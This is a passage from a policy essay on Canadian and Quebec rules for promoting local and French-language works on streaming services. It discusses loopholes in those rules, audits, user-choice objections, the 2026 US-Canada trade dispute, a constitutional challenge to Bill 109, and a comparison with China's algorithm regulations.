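The French rotation cap suggests adding a second measure aimed at the easiest way of meeting the first. A (catalogue) share of local titles needs a count of those titles as well, and an average exposure share needs the proportion of users who reach a minimum exposure. Each addition makes the rules more complicated. French radio now has several quota regimes, each with its own conditions, although Provendier and Victory found that most stations manage with suitable software.

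Combining the measures into one score is usually a mistake, because more of one can then make up for less of another. Some parties asked the CRTC to count each French song by an emerging artist as one and a half songs. A station could then have met a requirement for 65 French songs with 44, if all of them were by newcomers. The CRTC refused because it wanted any support for new artists to come on top of the French quota. Italy's points for prominence similarly allow a service to add a country label instead of changing its personalised suggestions.

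Checks should come at random times, because a company that knows which week the regulator will examine can behave well for that week. If a service falls short in ten weeks of the year, a regulator that examines five weeks chosen at random has a 67% chance of catching at least one. Since any week could be chosen, the service has to keep its logs for the whole year, which requires storage but little else.

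Targets also need to change once companies have learned to meet them with little effort. The CRTC warned about montages in 2006, capped them in 2011 and decided in 2022 to stop treating them as single songs, but the definition that did so was still in place in 2026. A regulator that can revise its measures only by rewriting regulations will usually be years behind the companies it regulates. The CRTC can adjust conditions for individual services more easily, which should help.

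Frequent revision can discourage services from exceeding their targets. If a service reaches 25% when its target is 20%, and the regulator responds by raising the target to 25%, the service will learn to do no more than the target requires. A regulator can reduce this risk by fixing the dates and sizes of increases in advance, so that a company keeps the benefit of doing better than required. It can still change the method of counting whenever it finds a loophole, so that companies don't keep the benefit of exploiting it.

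## Disputes over who may set the objective

Even if a regulator closes every loophole in a target, others may still object that it had no right to set the target. Platforms raise this objection on behalf of listeners, online creators raise it on their own behalf, and the US government raised it in trade talks. Canada's federal government may later raise a version of it against Quebec.

### What listeners choose

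The platforms responded to the CRTC's discoverability policy the day after it came out. In *Let Canadians Choose* (2026), Graham Davies, head of the music streaming association DIMA, wrote that "Canadians, not the CRTC, should decide what music they discover and enjoy".

In an earlier submission on music policy, the association DIMA (2025) pointed out that the federal cabinet has directed the CRTC to "respect audience choice" and to prefer rules that minimise the need for companies to change their algorithms. On this view, listeners already shape their recommendations through what they play, and a quota would impose someone else's preferences on them.

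Supporters of the policy reply that nobody chooses from a neutral list. Friends of Canadian Media (2026), an advocacy group, wants to keep Canadian voices from being "buried by global algorithms". The Spotify podcast experiment supports the general point, since changing the contents of one row changed how much people listened, even though they could still play any podcast they liked. The company decides how to fill that row for commercial reasons.

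The two sides are talking about different choices. A display rule leaves people free to play anything in the catalogue, but it also takes screen space from a song the listener would probably have preferred. This loss is usually small. DIMA makes a better point about incentives when it describes discoverability as something services compete on. A service that chooses poorly what to display can lose subscribers, but a regulator doesn't face that risk when it sets a bad target.

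DIMA also cites a poll in which 85% of people were satisfied with music streaming and 80% found it easy to discover Canadian music. The poll is decent evidence that people who want Canadian music can find it, but much weaker evidence about people who aren't looking for it.

The CRTC's *Perceptions of Canadian Programming and News* (2025) covers video instead, with a survey of 1,226 people in late 2024:

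- 60% said they could identify Canadian programmes when looking for something to watch, 25% said they couldn't, and the rest weren't sure.
- 15% considered a programme's country of origin very important, 37% somewhat important, and 47% not very or not at all important.
- 54% discovered new Canadian programmes through suggestions and advertisements from television and streaming services, about as many as through friends and family (55%).

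The 60% figure is probably too high under the official definition of "Canadian". When respondents were asked how they identify Canadian programmes, 72% mentioned a Canadian setting and only 29% mentioned the people behind the camera, who matter far more than the setting for certification.

Platforms can cite the 47% and supporters of a rule can cite the 54%, but the 47% is weaker evidence against a rule than it looks. Someone who doesn't care where a thriller comes from loses nothing if a Toronto thriller replaces an equally good one from Los Angeles. Indifferent people would tolerate the rule, though they didn't ask for it. People who mostly speak French at home were more likely to care about origin, so popular support for such a rule is probably higher in Quebec than in the rest of the country.

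People under 35 were more likely than older people to say they couldn't identify Canadian programmes, and the least likely to discover them through suggestions from television and streaming services. They watched more on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, which the federal rules mostly don't cover. A rule for Netflix's home page could therefore work as intended and still reach few of the people legislators worry about most.

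### What creators stand to lose

Extending the rules to YouTube and TikTok would reach more young people, but it would also affect creators whose works are not certified. As Freezenet's Drew Wilson argued, promoting certified works pushes everything else down.

Suppose a feed shows 20 videos, none of them certified and two of them by Canadians. A new rule meant to help Canadians reserves four of the 20 places for certified works. If the existing videos lose places in proportion, the two Canadян videos fall to 1.6 places on average. Their creators lose a fifth of their exposure, the same share as the Americans.

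The best reply for now is that the federal rules don't cover users' uploads. If that changes, engineers could still protect these creators by taking all four places from foreign videos. The platform would need to know which creators are Canadian, but if it asked uploaders, some foreign ones would claim to be Canadian.

Musicians have a related worry that a certificate could become a new barrier. DIMA told the CRTC that success on streaming no longer depends on knowing a radio programmer. But streaming already has gatekeepers, including the editors who choose and rank songs for Spotify's playlists.

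Nettwerk, a Canadian independent record label that DIMA quotes, raises a subtler objection. Nettwerk uses streaming data to decide which artists to sign. The label says that if a rule inflated Canadian artists' numbers, it could no longer trust them and would avoid signing Canadians. Services could largely prevent this perverse result by reporting plays from reserved places separately. Labels already have to interpret numbers that playlist editors have pushed up, and they can also check whether listeners return to a song without prompting.

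### Filters and defaults

A filter seems to satisfy everyone, because people who want Canadian or French-language works can switch it on without anyone else noticing. It also fits the cabinet's direction, since it can leave the ranking unchanged.

The weakness of a filter for local works is that people have to choose to use it. Only 15% of respondents to the CRTC's survey considered origin very important, and probably not all of them would look for the filter. Streaming companies could settle whether people would use one by publishing how many users ever open such a filter. Even a popular filter would mostly serve people who already want local works.

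Whether local promotion is on or off by default matters more than whether users can change the setting. If only 5% of users ever change it, the promotion reaches 5% of users when it is off by default and 95% when it is on. Leaving it on but letting users turn it off answers much of the user-choice objection without giving up the policy. It would also produce useful evidence, since legislators would have to take it seriously if a third of listeners in Montreal switched the promotion off.

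Companies could exploit an off switch by advertising it heavily or describing the promotion unattractively. A regulator would need to approve the wording and report separately on the people who opted out.

### The dispute with the United States

The trade dispute was at first mainly about money. On 21 May 2026, the day it published its discoverability policy, the CRTC told large streaming services to contribute 15% of their Canadian revenues to Canadian content, up from 5%. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American streaming companies, asked the cabinet to reconsider, and the US ambassador called on Canada to rescind the policy. *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers’ financial contributions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 3 June the government directed the CRTC to back down and offered the sector $600 million instead. When asked whether this was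 a concession to Washington, Prime Minister Mark Carney talked about the policy's cost to Canadians.

The trade lawyer Barry Appleton writes in *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026) that in July the Department of Justice told a court that the government intended to abolish the original 5% contribution as well. Foreign streamers had never paid it, because courts had suspended it during their appeal. Canada got little in return. That same month the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the administration would give Canada no credit for its trade concessions, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026).

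U.S.-Canada trade talks collapsed late on 21 August, and 50% tariffs on billions of dollars of Canadian goods took effect, according to Global News' *U.S.-Canada trade talks have collapsed* (2026). The two governments gave different accounts of why the talks failed.

Carney accused the Americans of trying to restrict Canada's other trade deals and its protections for language and culture. He called the cultural demands "threats" to the French language, according to AFP's *How the French language contributed to the US-Canada trade war* (2026). Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator, later told the CBC that in the final session that Friday night, the Americans were still asking Canada to remove its discoverability provisions.

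Greer denied making any last-minute demands. He said American negotiators had asked about the Online Streaming Act and Quebec's Bill 109, but that the subject was the "farthest thing from the redline" (The Canadian Press' *Trump's trade czar says U.S. didn't make last-minute trade demands* (2026)). But when President Trump was asked the day before whether the United States had changed its terms in the final hours, he replied, "That sounds like me." Greer called the remark "off the cuff".

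The Canadian side isn't entirely consistent either. Dominic LeBlanc, the minister responsible for trade with the United States, said in late August that the Americans had withdrawn their position on discoverability. MediaPolicy.ca's *The public got there first. Carney got there later* (2026) warned that Carney and Trump would each spin the story.

Most of these statements can be true together, since negotiators often keep asking for something they would give up to get a deal. There is good evidence that the Americans asked, because Charette said so on the record and Greer admits raising the laws. The evidence that discoverability made the talks fail is much weaker, because cars, metals and lumber were worth far more, and Appleton agrees with Canada's ambassador that no single issue was responsible.

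The law professor Michael Geist (2026) concludes in *Culture Off the Table* that the episode showed Ottawa was willing to give up compulsory payments for culture, but not its power over how companies distribute and promote it. Geist considers this a significant shift, because the cultural sector had long treated payments as the cornerstone of policy. The shift also makes policy rely more on ranking rules. These rules can't finance new films, so the supply of Canadian works now depends more on public money, which a later government can cut.

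The American objection to such rules is that they discriminate. *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Steve Verheul, a former Canadian chief negotiator, acknowledged that neutral rules are hard to design when so many of the largest digital companies are American. Canada can reply that its discoverability policy covers Canadian services too, but a rule that treats everyone alike can still burden some companies more than others. A Canadian service that already stocks and promotes many Canadian series would barely have to change its home page, while Netflix might have to rearrange its own.

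Appleton notes that a clause in a trade agreement is much harder to undo than a tariff, which takes only a signature to impose or lift. If Canada promised in such an agreement not to regulate discoverability, later Parliaments would have to break or renegotiate the agreement before they could set any objective.

The CRTC decided to proceed with its rules five days after the collapse. In October, Meredith Lilly, a trade specialist at Carleton University, predicted that the two countries would eventually agree to leave compulsory payments off and let Canada keep its discoverability rules. American companies want more. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reported on 2 November that a group representing Amazon, Google and Apple had asked the White House to press Canada to scrap the whole Online Streaming Act.

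Later that month, Canada's negotiators argued in private for a near-term deal, according to *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026). On 2 December, Charette said publicly that an interim agreement was possible (*Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message*, The Canadian Press, 2026). Charette spoke about tariffs, and it is unclear whether the negotiations still cover discoverability. Trump has threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50% on 1 January, which gives Canada a reason to hurry.

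### Ottawa against Quebec

Ottawa may soon oppose one of the laws it defended in those talks, Quebec's Bill 109. *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online* (Geist, 2026) argues that the bill is unconstitutional because broadcasting falls under federal jurisdiction. Geist expects a court challenge if the law takes effect, and expects Ottawa to support the challenge. The United States and Canada would then both oppose the law, for quite different reasons.

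Geist also objects to the law's content because it lets the government set a required proportion of French-language works, which services might meet by removing English-language ones. That risk is serious if the proportion applies to the catalogue, but mostly disappears if it applies to what people see on their screens.

Quebec's best answer is that the law concerns language and culture, not broadcasting. Canadian courts decide these disputes by asking what a law is mainly about, and two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s show how fine the distinction can be. In 1977 the court ruled that Quebec couldn't regulate cable television, because cable systems were part of broadcasting, which is a federal responsibility. Weeks later it let Quebec restrict Kellogg's television commercials aimed at children, because the restrictions regulated the advertiser and not the broadcaster.

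Under Bill 109, a duty to display a given share of French songs looks more like the cable case, because it applies to the streaming service itself and concerns what it presents. A duty to let users set an interface to French looks more like consumer protection, and Quebec already requires French on product packaging. A court could therefore uphold the interface rules and strike down the required share of French songs, the part that would change the ranking. Quebec could still argue that on-demand streaming differs from cable because each user decides what to play.

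The challenge may not come for a while, because Quebec still has to set up an office to oversee the law and write the regulations that will determine which platforms it covers.

### The same lever in China

A government that can make recommender systems rank French songs higher could use the same power to promote praise of itself. China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, in force since 1 March 2022, are an example of this in law.

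Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a phrase that Chinese officials use for uplifting content that supports the Communist Party's line. Article 11 requires them to actively present information that fits mainstream values in prominent places, including the first screen of the home page, lists of popular searches, rankings and pop-up windows. Implementing this prominence rule requires the same labels, score bonuses and reserved places as a rule for French songs.

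The Provisions also protect users in ways that Canada's policy doesn't. Article 17 requires companies to offer an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics, or an easy way to switch recommendations off. Users can also delete the tags a service has attached to them. So the presence of user controls isn't enough to distinguish a legitimate rule from political control.

| Test | Canada's federal rules | Quebec's law | China's 2022 rules |
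|---|---|---|---|
| What earns promotion | Who made the work, and in some cases its language | The language of the original | Agreement with official values |
| Who decides | The CRTC, subject to cabinet directions | The provincial government, by regulation | The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other state bodies |
| How open the process is | Public consultations, hearings and published dissents | Public debate on the law; regulations still to come | Public comments on a draft |
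| What courts can do | Suspend or overturn decisions | Strike down all or part of the law | Little, since courts answer to the Communist Party |
| How people can leave | Play something else or change service | The same | Switch off personalisation, but the state blocks many foreign services |

The content of the goal matters most. A Canadian documentary counts as Canadian whether it attacks or praises the prime minister, so the government can't use the rule to favour a view unless it first changes what qualifies. Under China's rules, content qualifies based on the view it expresses.

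Some democratic proposals lie in between. The eleven European governments that asked in May for binding prominence rules were concerned mainly with reliable information, which means somebody has to decide which sources are reliable. Germany's regulators choose which private broadcasters have "public value". Such decisions are much closer to judging opinions than checking a song's language is, so they need stronger protection from the government in power.

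Canada's regulator, the CRTC, is less independent than its formal position suggests. The cabinet took 13 days to tell it to reverse its decision on contributions, while the United States was pressing for the reversal. Elected governments should be able to overrule regulators on questions of money. The same power would be more worrying if a cabinet used it to change which works a platform must promote. Quebec has even less separation between government and regulator, because the government itself will set the proportions.

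The CRTC's process is formally open. Its consultation on music ran from February to May 2025, with a public hearing in September (CRTC's *Consultation on Canadian content for audio services*). Companies and creators' groups took part and could respond to one another, although DIMA complained that the CRTC admitted 226 pages of new reports on the last day. The wider public mostly doesn't take part. In a survey of 2,554 people in autumn 2025, 22% said they knew how to take part in a consultation, and 32% trusted the CRTC to regulate in the public interest (CRTC's *Public opinion research tracker*, 2026). A third didn't know enough about the CRTC to have an opinion of it. The claim that a ranking target expresses what Canadians want would be stronger if Parliament voted on the target.

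Courts can restrain the CRTC, as they did when foreign streamers got their payments suspended. This protects companies well, but a listener who dislikes the new recommendations, or a creator who loses a fifth of their audience, doesn't have the companies' lawyers and will find it hard to prove the harm. For them, leaving a service is the more practical safeguard, but it weakens as a rule spreads to more services. A listener annoyed by one service's French songs can switch to another, but switching won't help if every service has the same target. An off switch for the required recommendations would again give listeners a way to avoid them.
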